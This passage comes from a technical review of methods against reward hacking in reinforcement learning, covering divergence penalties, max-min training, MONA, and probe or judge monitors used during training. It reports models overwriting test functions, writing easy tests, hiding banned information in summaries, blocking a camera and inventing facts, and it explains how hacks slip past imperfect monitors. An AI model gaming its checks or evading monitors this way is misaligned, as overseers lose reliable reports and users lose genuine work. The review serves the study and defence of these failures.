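It is zero if the two policies visit everything equally often, and it grows fastest when the new policy often visits something that the reference policy rarely did. Let $G$ be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and $G^*$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

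$$G^* \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big)$$

In these units, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder that, under the reference policy, is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Changing the policy can raise the average remainder by at most that standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the true reward.

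Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent has gained 1.5 standard deviations of proxy reward. The remainder has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the divergence is 4, the remainder can account for at most 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 of the gain. At least 0.3 must then come from the true reward, so the guaranteed true gain is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. If the divergence is 9, the remainder could account for 1.8, which is more than the whole gain, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. The guarantee disappears once the divergence reaches 6.25.

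This suggests training the agent to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty, $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theorem also suggests setting $\lambda = \sigma_R\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma_R$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, so the penalty can be weaker when the correlation $r$ is higher.

An agent that optimised this objective perfectly would never do worse than the reference policy, because it could always copy that policy without penalty. But it might not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where a better policy exists but no policy has a guaranteed gain. The divergence is also infinite for a policy that does anything the reference policy never does, so the penalty rules out any improvement that requires new behaviour.

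### Why the penalty counts visits

Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the trained policy and a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often the two policies visit each state, instead of their action probabilities, and using chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to large changes in the states it reaches. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same doses as the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states visited catches this because the reference policy rarely let glucose get there.

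The problem extends beyond insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty based on action probabilities, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true return. In their construction, the agent can leave a good state for a bad one that it can't escape, and the proxy wrongly gives the bad state a higher reward. If the reference policy leaves with a probability of 1 percent per step and the new policy with 2 percent, the KL divergence between their action probabilities in the good state is only about 0.004. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy spends a third less discounted time in the good state and a third more in the bad one.

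The case for chi-squared over KL divergence is that it grows much faster when rare behaviour becomes common. Suppose the reference policy spends a thousandth of its time on some action, and the new policy spends a hundredth. That action adds about 0.02 to the KL divergence and 0.08 to the chi-squared divergence. If the new policy's share rises to a tenth, the KL term reaches 0.46 and the chi-squared term 9.8, increases of about 20-fold and 120-fold. A chi-squared penalty can therefore be weak for ordinary changes and still stop an agent from building its whole strategy around a loophole.

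State visits are harder to compare than actions because a policy network outputs its action probabilities directly, but nobody has a formula for how often it will reach each state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator, a second network that predicts which of the two policies produced a given state and action. The output of a well-trained discriminator shows how much more often the new policy visits that state-action pair, and the algorithm subtracts a corresponding penalty from the reward. They call this method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO.

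For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the distinction between actions and visits doesn't matter, though the choice between KL and chi-squared still does. The prompts come from a fixed collection and each answer counts as a single action, so the answer probabilities determine the visits.

### How much improvement survived

Laidlaw and colleagues tested different training penalties in the traffic, insulin and tomato simulations, in a pandemic simulator and on a language model. In the pandemic task, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political damage the agent's decisions cause. The table gives the median true return over five runs, with traffic and insulin scores in thousands.

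| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Oracle | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |
| Share of gap closed, KL on actions | 70% | 1% | −3% |
| Share of gap closed, chi-squared on visits | 84% | 11% | 86% |

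Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. The chi-squared penalty on visits also kept most of the available improvement in traffic and insulin control, but very little in the pandemic task. The best of the other variants in that task was a KL penalty on visits to states alone, and it closed only 21 percent of the gap.

The pandemic result shows how much this safeguard can limit performance. The reference policy imitated a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used, and the oracle did far better. The best policy may have been too different from the reference to reach under the penalty. The proxy also omitted political cost, which probably hurt performance too, since an agent can't pursue improvements that its reward doesn't measure.

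A good reference policy makes the safeguard seem to sacrifice less performance. In the tomato game, where the safeguarded agent improved more than the oracle did, the researchers made the reference policy by training on the true reward and then adding a 10 percent chance of a random action. The agent can improve a lot by removing most of that randomness, while staying close to the reference. Designers who lack the true reward can't make a reference policy this way.

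The figures in the table are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true return. Outside an experiment, nobody could choose it like that. In traffic, the choice mattered a great deal:

- At the best strength, the median score was −1.15.
- At half that strength, the median was −1.35, but the runs varied so widely that some must have hacked.
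- At a quarter, the median was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty.
- At five times the best strength, it was −1.85, which closes 32 percent of the gap.

In the traffic task, a designer unsure of the right penalty strength would therefore do better to choose one that is too strong than one that is too weak. But in the insulin task, a penalty five times the best strength gave −113.3, well below the reference policy. In theory, a very strong penalty should return the agent to the reference policy, so the drop presumably came from approximations in training.

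The theory does help narrow the search. The best strength relative to the proxy's standard deviation was 0.2 in traffic, insulin control and the tomato game, which is the value the formula gives for a correlation of 0.98. A designer who used 0.2 everywhere would have matched the best result in those three tasks, but would have closed less than 1 percent of the gap in the pandemic task, where the best value was 0.02.

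In the language-model experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and the model trained without a penalty fell to 9.16. At their best settings, the two penalties scored about the same, 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared, but the chi-squared penalty was more reliable. It beat the reference policy over a hundredfold range of strengths, while the KL penalty did so at only two neighbouring strengths, about a factor of three apart. When another language model compared the answers with the reference policy's, the worst of the five chi-squared runs won 52 percent of the time. The worst KL run won 12 percent, which means that run had hacked even at the best KL setting.

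This task has no oracle. When the researchers considered training a model directly on the larger reward model, they found that with enough optimisation the trained model could hack that reward model too.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

ORPO optimises a single proxy reward minus a penalty. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, since any of these could be the true reward. They train the agent to maximise its return under whichever of these rewards gives the lowest return, which is a max-min problem.

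The adversary has limited freedom. In standard deviations, every reward in the set equals $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times some other quantity that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses that quantity, and does the most damage by giving low values to whatever the agent visits more often than the reference policy did. The worst-case true gain is then

$$r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

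Subtracting $G^2$ removes the part of the change in visits that follows the proxy, which the adversary can't use against the agent. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, the result is 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.32, or about 0.41, slightly more than the 0.375 from Theorem 5.1. It is also the exact worst case, so no argument from the same assumptions can guarantee more.

Setting each formula to zero shows that both guarantees reach zero at the same divergence, 6.25 in this example. The same policies are therefore certain to match or beat the reference policy under both, but the best of those policies can differ. When the correlation is weak, the max-min objective also has a much larger penalty relative to the proxy gain than ORPO does. Its penalty has a relative weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, compared with $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ in ORPO. These weights are 0.75 and 0.6 at a correlation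 of 0.8, and 3.2 and 0.95 at 0.3.

An agent trained to handle every possible reward may guard against unrealistic ones. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a linear version, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In traffic, the features might be speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can change the weights but can't choose a reward that, for example, punishes a single stretch of road.

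They compared both versions with ORPO on true return. The traffic scores are based on a different reference policy than those in the previous table, so only comparisons within this table are meaningful.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | not tested |
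| Tomato game | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | not tested |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | not tested |

Max-min's extra caution made its improvement smaller than ORPO's in three of the five tasks, by about 25 percent in traffic, 27 percent in the tomato game and 35 percent with the language model. The caution helped in the pandemic task, where ORPO ended below the reference policy and max-min did not. The comparison slightly favors ORPO, because its penalty strength came from a search that used the true reward, while Liu and colleagues chose their correlation setting by worst-case performance.

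The linear version performed almost as well as ORPO in the traffic task and did best in the pandemic task. Knowing something about the form of the true reward reduced the performance lost to caution, because the agent no longer had to guard against implausible rewards.

Max-min did far better than ORPO on worst-case return, which it was designed to raise. In traffic, the worst-case score was about −268 standard deviations for max-min and −19,600 for ORPO. But max-min's score was negative in all five tasks, and the reference policy's is zero by construction, so the theory did not guarantee that any of these agents would beat the reference policy, although all of them did. Only the linear version had a positive worst-case score, in both traffic and the pandemic task, and only if the proxy's features were the right ones. When the adversary could use the true reward's features, both scores fell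 slightly below zero.

Estimating the divergence is part of the difficulty. In theory, the penalty is infinite for visiting a situation that the reference policy never reaches, but ORPO's traffic agent spent about 0.04 percent of its time in such situations because the discriminator had too little training to detect them. Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator more thoroughly and halved that time. ORPO's score then rose from −12.84 to −11.06 in the pandemic task, so it no longer hacked, but fell from −666 to −799 in traffic and from 9.10 to 7.96 in the tomato game. Some of ORPO's original improvement may have depended on a penalty that was weaker than intended.

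Max-min also requires a value for $r$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. When Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.8 in traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced an agent that beat the reference policy. In the tomato game, values from 0.2 to 0.6 did, while 0.1 and values of 0.7 or more led to scores of about 1 or less.

Their explanation is that a high setting makes the agent rely too much on the proxy, while a very low one makes it prepare for such extreme rewards that its ordinary performance suffers. They recommend starting with a moderate value. But over-caution alone should leave the agent performing about as well as the reference policy, and at a setting of 0.1 it did far worse in both tasks. The training procedure seems to have optimised the most cautious objectives poorly.

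The two teams also got very different results from the same method. With the strongest ORPO penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report a true return of 7.99 in the tomato game, while Liu and colleagues report 0.46 at the same nominal strength. Neither team explains the difference, but it suggests that implementation details matter as much as the form of the penalty.

### When no penalty strength works

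Searching for a good penalty strength is useful only if one exists. Opryshko and colleagues tested whether one does by comparing three policies: the frozen reference policy, a policy that hacks, and the oracle. Under a workable penalty, the oracle must score higher than the other two. If the hacking policy scores highest, the penalty fails to discourage hacking, and if the frozen policy scores highest, the agent has no reason to learn.

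Write $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_O$ for the proxy returns of the frozen, hacking and oracle policies, and $D_H$ and $D_O$ for the distances of the hacking and oracle policies from the frozen one. Each policy scores its proxy return minus $\lambda$ times its distance. The frozen policy pays no penalty, so the oracle beats it if $J_O - \lambda D_O > J_F$. This sets an upper limit on the penalty strength:

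$$\lambda < \frac{J_O - J_F}{D_O}$$

The oracle beats the hack if $J_O - \lambda D_O > J_H - \lambda D_H$, or $\lambda(D_H - D_O) > J_H - J_O$. When the hack is further from the frozen policy than the oracle is, dividing by the positive difference in distance gives a lower limit:

$$\lambda > \frac{J_H - J_O}{D_H - D_O}$$

If the hack has a higher proxy return than the oracle and is no farther away, no positive penalty can help, because any penalty lowers the oracle's score at least as much as the hack's.

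In the invented example, the proxy returns are 2 for the starting policy, 6 for the honest improvement and 9 for the hack. Suppose the honest improvement is at distance 2 and the hack at distance 3. Then no penalty strength makes the agent choose the honest improvement. The strength would have to be below (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 for the honest improvement to beat the starting policy, and above (9 − 6) / (3 − 2) = 3 for it to beat the hack. At a strength of 1.5, the hack wins with 4.5 points, ahead of 3 for the honest improvement. At 2.5, the starting policy wins with 2 points, ahead of 1.5 for the hack and 1 for the honest improvement.

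If the hack is at distance 6 instead, the honest improvement scores highest at any strength between 0.75 and 2. At a strength of 1, for example, the honest improvement scores 4, the hack 3 and the starting policy 2.

Combining the two limits gives a simpler rule. A workable strength exists only if

$$\frac{D_H}{D_O} > \frac{J_H - J_F}{J_O - J_F}$$

In the example, the hack raises the proxy by 7 and the honest improvement raises it by 4. A distance penalty can therefore exclude the hack and still allow the honest improvement only if the hack is at least 1.75 times as far from the reference policy. The more a hack raises the proxy, the farther away it must be for the penalty to do both.

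Opryshko and colleagues checked the condition in the four gridworlds where they had tested their update gate. For each of ten runs, they trained the three policies, estimated their visits and returns from 1,000 episodes, and tested whether any positive $\lambda$ would work. The policies always picked the action with the highest estimated value, so the researchers first added randomness in one of two ways. Under softmax, actions with higher estimated values are more likely. Under ε-greedy, the agent has a 5 percent chance of acting at random and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The table shows the percentage of runs in which some positive $\lambda$ would work.

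| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No strength was workable in Rocks and Diamonds, as the rule predicts for a hack that yields as much reward as the switch in that game. In the other games, whether a workable strength existed depended heavily on how the researchers added randomness. A strength that worked in one run might also fail in another, so a designer who had to fix one value in advance would do worse than these percentages suggest.

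The test is harsh in that it requires the oracle to come out ahead. A penalised agent isn't limited to three policies, and it might settle on a fourth that improves on the frozen policy without hacking or matching the oracle. The test is also lenient in that a penalty that excludes this hack may allow others. The results are better evidence about these reference policies than about penalties in general. The frozen policies had learned in a copy of the game without the loophole, and they had to change a lot to make real progress. Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results in their own tomato game, where the reference policy was already close to the best one.

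### Limiting how far ahead the agent plans

Many hacks only pay off after some preparation. The traffic agent, for instance, first has to park a car on the ramp before the highway speeds up. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because it credits each action with all the reward that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose each action as if nothing came after it:

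$$\max_a \; R(s_t, a) + A(s_t, a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is the approval of an overseer, which may be a person or another model. The overseer looks ahead and judges how useful the action seems for the whole task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The agent has no incentive to prepare a hack, because the later reward doesn't count towards the earlier step.

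Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and the code got worse at solving the actual problem. With MONA, the success of the code no longer rewarded the choice of tests, and the model didn't learn this trick.
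- **Reviewing loan applications.** A language model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then makes a decision from the summary. The reward for the decision was biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to smuggle the information into its summaries, and MONA did not.
- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a gridworld earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole, but the designers want only one box there. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera's view with one box and then push in others. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

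In these experiments, MONA's improvement came only from cutting the link between an early step and a later reward. The overseer didn't have to detect the hack, and MONA used no information that ordinary training lacked.

The same cut can remove honest plans. In an invented example, a task lasts ten steps and ordinary work earns 1 point per step, for a total of 10. The agent could instead spend three steps fetching a better tool and then earn 3 points per step, for a total of 21. Or it could spend three steps blocking a camera and then collect 5 points of proxy reward per step, for a total of 35, none of it for real work.

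An agent that looks $h$ steps ahead prefers the tool to ordinary work if $3(h - 3) > h$, which requires a horizon of at least five steps. It prefers blocking the camera to ordinary work if $5(h - 3) > h$, which requires at least four. Every horizon long enough for the tool is also long enough for the hack, so an agent prevented from hacking just by shortening its plans would also lose the 11 extra points.

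Approval is meant to recover them. If the overseer sees why the tool is useful and adds 2 points to each step towards it, an agent with a horizon of one step prefers fetching the tool to earning 1 point from ordinary work. If the overseer gives no approval for blocking the camera, the agent has no reason to block it. But if the overseer doesn't see why the tool is useful, the agent never fetches it and its score stays at 10. MONA can therefore lose performance wherever a good plan is too long or too unusual for the overseer to appreciate, and those are the plans a very capable planner could help with most.

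How well MONA protects against reward hacking depends on what counts as a step. In the two language-model environments, a step was a whole piece of writing, and training still optimised everything within it. A model that can cheat within a single answer, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs, gains as much from cheating under MONA as under ordinary training.

The overseer also has to approve each step based on a prediction of how it will turn out. An overseer who waited for the results and then approved the steps of successful plans would no longer overlook the better tool. But they would also approve blocking the camera, because that plan would appear to have succeeded, and the agent would learn to do it.

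## Penalising or discarding hacks detected during training

Developers train many language models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, but a model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Developers can run a monitor during training to detect these hacks, then either lower their reward or leave them out of the update. In principle, this need not reduce performance, because honest answers keep their full reward. But monitors make mistakes, and both missed hacks and wrongly flagged honest answers can leave the model worse at its task.

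### Where the monitor enters training

Most of the relevant experiments use GRPO, which compares each answer with a group of answers to the same problem. An answer's advantage is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average reward $\bar r$, divided by the spread $s$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

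A penalty lowers the reward of each flagged answer before the algorithm computes the group's average reward. Screening removes flagged answers from the group, so they affect neither the average nor the update.

In an invented example, an answer earns 0.5 for correctly formatted code and 3 more for passing the tests. The model writes four answers to one problem: a correct solution, a hack that also passes, and two that fail the tests without hacking. The table shows the advantages before they are divided by the spread, assuming the monitor catches the hack.

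| | Correct solution | Hack | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | +2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Screening | +2 | no effect | −1 |

Without a monitor to detect hacks, training reinforces a hack as strongly as a correct solution. Penalising a detected hack makes the model less likely to repeat it, whereas discarding the sample only avoids reinforcing the hack.

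The penalty has less effect on a problem the model can't solve. A caught hack and three honest failures would all earn 0.5, so all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

### A benchmark with a known loophole

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared penalties and screening on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. The model was trained on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, with the same rewards as in the example above. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 256 answers per step.

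The prompt included the name of the function that would run the tests. If the model's answer defined a function with the same name, that definition replaced the real one, so the model could write its own tests. The prompt didn't explain this loophole. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's version of the tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. When trained with the loophole open and no monitor, it began hacking heavily after 80 to 100 steps in every run. The trained models hacked about 79 percent of the time, and another 14 percent of the time they solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

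Some of this may have been confusion about the function's purpose. When the researchers explained in the prompt that the function raises an error if a test fails, the hacking rate was only about 21 percent, though they tried this in just one run. They take the remaining hacks as evidence that the model was not simply misunderstanding the task.

For comparison, they trained a baseline on the same problems with the loophole closed. The baseline's reward came from the real tests, so it served as an oracle. The researchers measured task performance on 113 other problems, also with the loophole closed, and ran every method with three random seeds. They tested penalties of 3 and screening with five monitors:

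- A perfect monitor used the real tests to identify every hack.
- Two simulated monitors had accuracies of 90 and 70 percent. The researchers made them by flipping some of the perfect monitor's verdicts.
- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text.
- A judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, read each answer and decided whether it was a hack.

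(They also tried changing the training instructions, which gave less reliable protection.)

With the perfect monitor, penalties held hacking at about 0 percent and screening held it at 0.9 percent. In both cases, the models surprisingly also solved more problems than the loophole-free baseline, though this could reflect a weakness in the baseline. Preventing hacks did not require giving up performance, at least in this setting. But the perfect monitor depended on the real tests, and a designer who can run those on every answer could use them as the reward instead.

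### What a monitor's mistakes cost

The monitor's accuracy during training correlated with the model's programming performance afterwards, at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties.

The monitor's accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the final hacking rate. In most runs, hacking either disappeared or rose to a rate of 40 to 60 percent. Even a poor monitor often prevented this rise, but the model learned less about programming.

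False alarms explain much of this loss. Under screening, each false alarm removes an honest answer that the model could have learned from. In one run, a probe eventually discarded more than half of all answers. Correct solutions were already rare, so the few hacks that the probe missed strongly influenced each update, and hacking soon became dominant.

If detected hacks are penalised, a false alarm on a correct solution lowers its reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the same reward as a failed solution. GRPO assigns the reward to the whole answer, so nothing indicates which part of the code caused the penalty. The model may therefore learn to avoid good programming habits that happened to appear in flagged answers.

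Penalties harmed learning slightly more than screening did. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But penalties stopped more hacking. The final hacking rate exceeded 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run.

The judge showed both effects. It caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of hacks, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50 percent, which implies many false alarms. Using it to penalise hacks still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking. With either method, the judge led to much worse programming performance than the probe or the perfect monitor did.

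Screening also has a weakness that even a perfect monitor wouldn't fix. Under the benchmark's definition, an answer that solves the problem and also replaces the tests is not a hack, so it passes screening and receives a reward of 3.5. Training then reinforces replacing the tests along with the correct solution. A penalty based on the same definition misses these answers too, but it discourages replacing tests whenever the monitor catches a full hack.

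### How large the penalty has to be

In one run, the model learned to hack even though the simulated monitor caught 90 percent of its hacks. *Steering RL Training* explains this with a short calculation. After the penalty of 3, a caught hack earned 0.5, while a missed one earned the full 3.5. The average reward for hacking was therefore

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest failure earned only 0.5. On a problem that the model couldn't solve, hacking was still the better choice, so training reinforced it.

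If the monitor catches a fraction $d$ of hacks and the penalty is $P$, the average reward for hacking is $3.5 - dP$. This falls below 0.5 only if

$$P > \frac{3}{d}$$

The penalty must exceed 3.33 at 90 percent detection, 4.29 at 70 percent, and 6 at 50 percent. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4 for their case, which would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.1.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which also lower the reward for honest failures. If the monitor wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of these failures, their average reward is $0.5 - fP$, and the condition becomes $P > 3/(d-f)$. With 90 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, the penalty must exceed 3.75. A penalty of 4 is still enough, but it makes each false alarm more damaging, because a correct solution that is wrongly flagged earns −0.5, less than an unflagged failure.

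Honest attempts sometimes succeed, which raises their average reward. With a penalty of 3 and the same error rates, if a fraction $q$ of honest attempts succeed, their average reward is $0.5 + 3q - 0.3$. This exceeds the 0.8 for hacking when more than 20 percent succeed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives the honest average as about 1.25 in its later experiments, where the model solved about 35 percent of problems by the time hacking broke out.

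But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the average across problems can be misleading. Hacking still increases the expected reward on every problem that the model solves less than 20 percent of the time. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that their model learned to exploit a faulty judge only on hard problems.

Another option is to cancel the whole reward. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge examined code that passed the tests, and answers it classed as successful hacks received zero reward. With LeetCode's rewards and 90 percent detection, hacking would then earn 0.35 on average, less than an honest failure.

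### Why a less accurate monitor did better

The probe was only about 80 percent accurate during the penalty runs, yet none of the three runs led to hacking. With the simulated monitor at 90 percent accuracy, one of three runs led to hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15 percent.

One reason is that accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed hacks and false alarms. Each run produced about 51,000 answers, and under the probe's penalty no run contained more than three hacks. Nearly all the answers behind the 80 percent figure were therefore honest, and the probe wrongly flagged about a fifth of them. The figure is almost no evidence of what share of hacks the probe would catch. The probe may have caught nearly all the early hacks, whereas the simulated monitor was designed to miss one in ten.

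The researchers suggest that the probe may also have detected precursors of hacking. If so, some of its apparent false alarms were useful, because they discouraged the model from moving towards the loophole before it had completed a hack.

The probe's training examples also included hacks from models that had already learned to exploit loopholes in this environment, so the problem was already known. Designers often lack such examples. The difference of one run in three could also easily be due to chance.

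### More seeds and longer training

In their 2026 follow-up, Wong and colleagues used ten seeds and trained for 400 steps. Reversing the earlier order, simulated monitors with accuracies of 70 and 90 percent matched or outperformed real ones at both preventing hacking and preserving performance. With penalties from a real probe or judge, most runs ended in hacking. Compared with before training, the model was only slightly better at programming with the judge and slightly worse with the probe.

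The monitors had also changed. The new probe learned from general examples of deception, and the new judge's instructions didn't mention the loophole. A probe trained on hacks from the environment again suppressed hacking, so the reversal seems to depend at least partly on how much the designers knew about the hack beforehand.

In both studies, some runs drifted towards answers that the monitor missed. A simulated monitor makes its errors at random, so it is equally likely to miss every kind of hack. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern, so it might catch 90 percent of hacks overall but miss one particular kind every time. That kind would always earn 3.5, however large the penalty.

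A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work. The language models Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 both classified about 85 percent of sample answers correctly. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

With longer training, screening also failed to prevent hacking in four of ten runs, even with perfect labels, because the model kept learning to replace the tests in answers that didn't count as hacks. A monitor that flags more answers can remove many of these too, but it raises more false alarms.

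The results depended on the strength of the penalty, as the reward calculation predicts. Penalties half the size of the reward for correct code failed to prevent hacking. Stronger penalties worked better but could outweigh the reward for solving problems. When the researchers made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score, with a maximum of twice the reward for correct code, 40 percent of runs collapsed and produced almost no correct answers.

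Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe for screening.

In the first task, the model answered medical questions and earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. The improved methods lowered hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of loophole-free training. Compared with unprotected training, performance was 1.2 points lower with the probe and no lower with the judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), an earlier workshop paper on the coding and medical tasks, also reports that its best methods performed about as well as loophole-free training.

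In the second task, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the number of facts. Unprotected models learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but much of the possible improvement in accuracy was lost:

| Training | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23% |
| No monitor | 11% |
| Improved judge | 32% |
| Loophole-free | 49% |

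The protected model closed about 35 percent of the accuracy gap between the starting model and the loophole-free one. It still scored lower than the unprotected model on the study's official performance measure (1.25 compared with 1.46), but only because that measure adds together detail, accuracy and writing quality, so a long list of false claims can outscore a shorter, more accurate biography.

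Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. Their model was small and wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the results may not apply to larger reasoning models.

### Results in other models

The best evidence from a reasoning model is more encouraging. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems whose tests had several flaws. The instructions described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them, but with ordinary training it still learned to exploit them often.

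Their monitor reads the model's internal activations. They prepared it before training, using examples of honest work and hacking written by another language model, and then kept it unchanged. In an evaluation on 553 answers from a model that had learned to hack, it caught every answer labelled as a hack and flagged 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning related to hacking.

During training, they penalised the individual pieces of text that the monitor flagged. Heavily flagged answers also lost their reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the model solved more new problems without hacking than either the starting model or a model trained without the monitor. A simple linear probe worked about as well, but training with an even simpler monitor ended early when the reward collapsed.

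Penalising particular passages rather than whole answers may have reduced the damage from false alarms, since honest code elsewhere in the answer doesn't receive the same penalty. *Steering RL Training* had suggested this as a way to preserve learning. The monitor also made few false alarms, and its designers knew what kinds of hack to expect. The baseline was trained in the same flawed environment, so the comparison shows that the monitor was better than no protection, but not how close the model came to what it could have achieved by training in an environment without loopholes.

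Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, include that comparison for two smaller models. They adapted the LeetCode environment and gave each answer a score for how strongly the model's activations resembled those for taking a shortcut. Answers with above-average scores had their rewards discounted:

$$r' = r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-z}}\right)$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the score lies above the group's average, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount. The results in the table use $\alpha = 2$. Wu and Tang measured hacking with the loophole open and problem-solving with it closed.

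| Model | Training | Hacking rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, no discount | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, discount | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole-free, no discount | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole-free, discount | 2.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole, no discount | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole, discount | 15.1% | 5.1% |
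| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole-free, no discount | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole-free, discount | 1.8% | 6.8% |

The discount recovered about 77 percent of the performance Phi-4-mini had lost to the loophole, and about 65 percent of what Llama had lost. It made almost no difference when there was no loophole, so the discount itself did little harm to learning. The remaining loss probably came from hacking it failed to prevent.

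The discount also had to be strong enough to remove the incentive to hack. With $\alpha = 1$, a successful hack one standard deviation above the average still earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure with a low score. With $\alpha = 2$, the same hack earns −1.62. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0 percent with $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9 percent with $\alpha = 2$.

A strong penalty can't make up for a monitor that never detects some hacks. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code arithmetic task and penalised the hacks that a monitor detected. The monitor caught every hack of one kind and none of any other. The penalty eliminated the detectable kind, but the model still hacked in about 26 percent of its answers, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Checking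 the finished model with the same monitor would have revealed no hacks.

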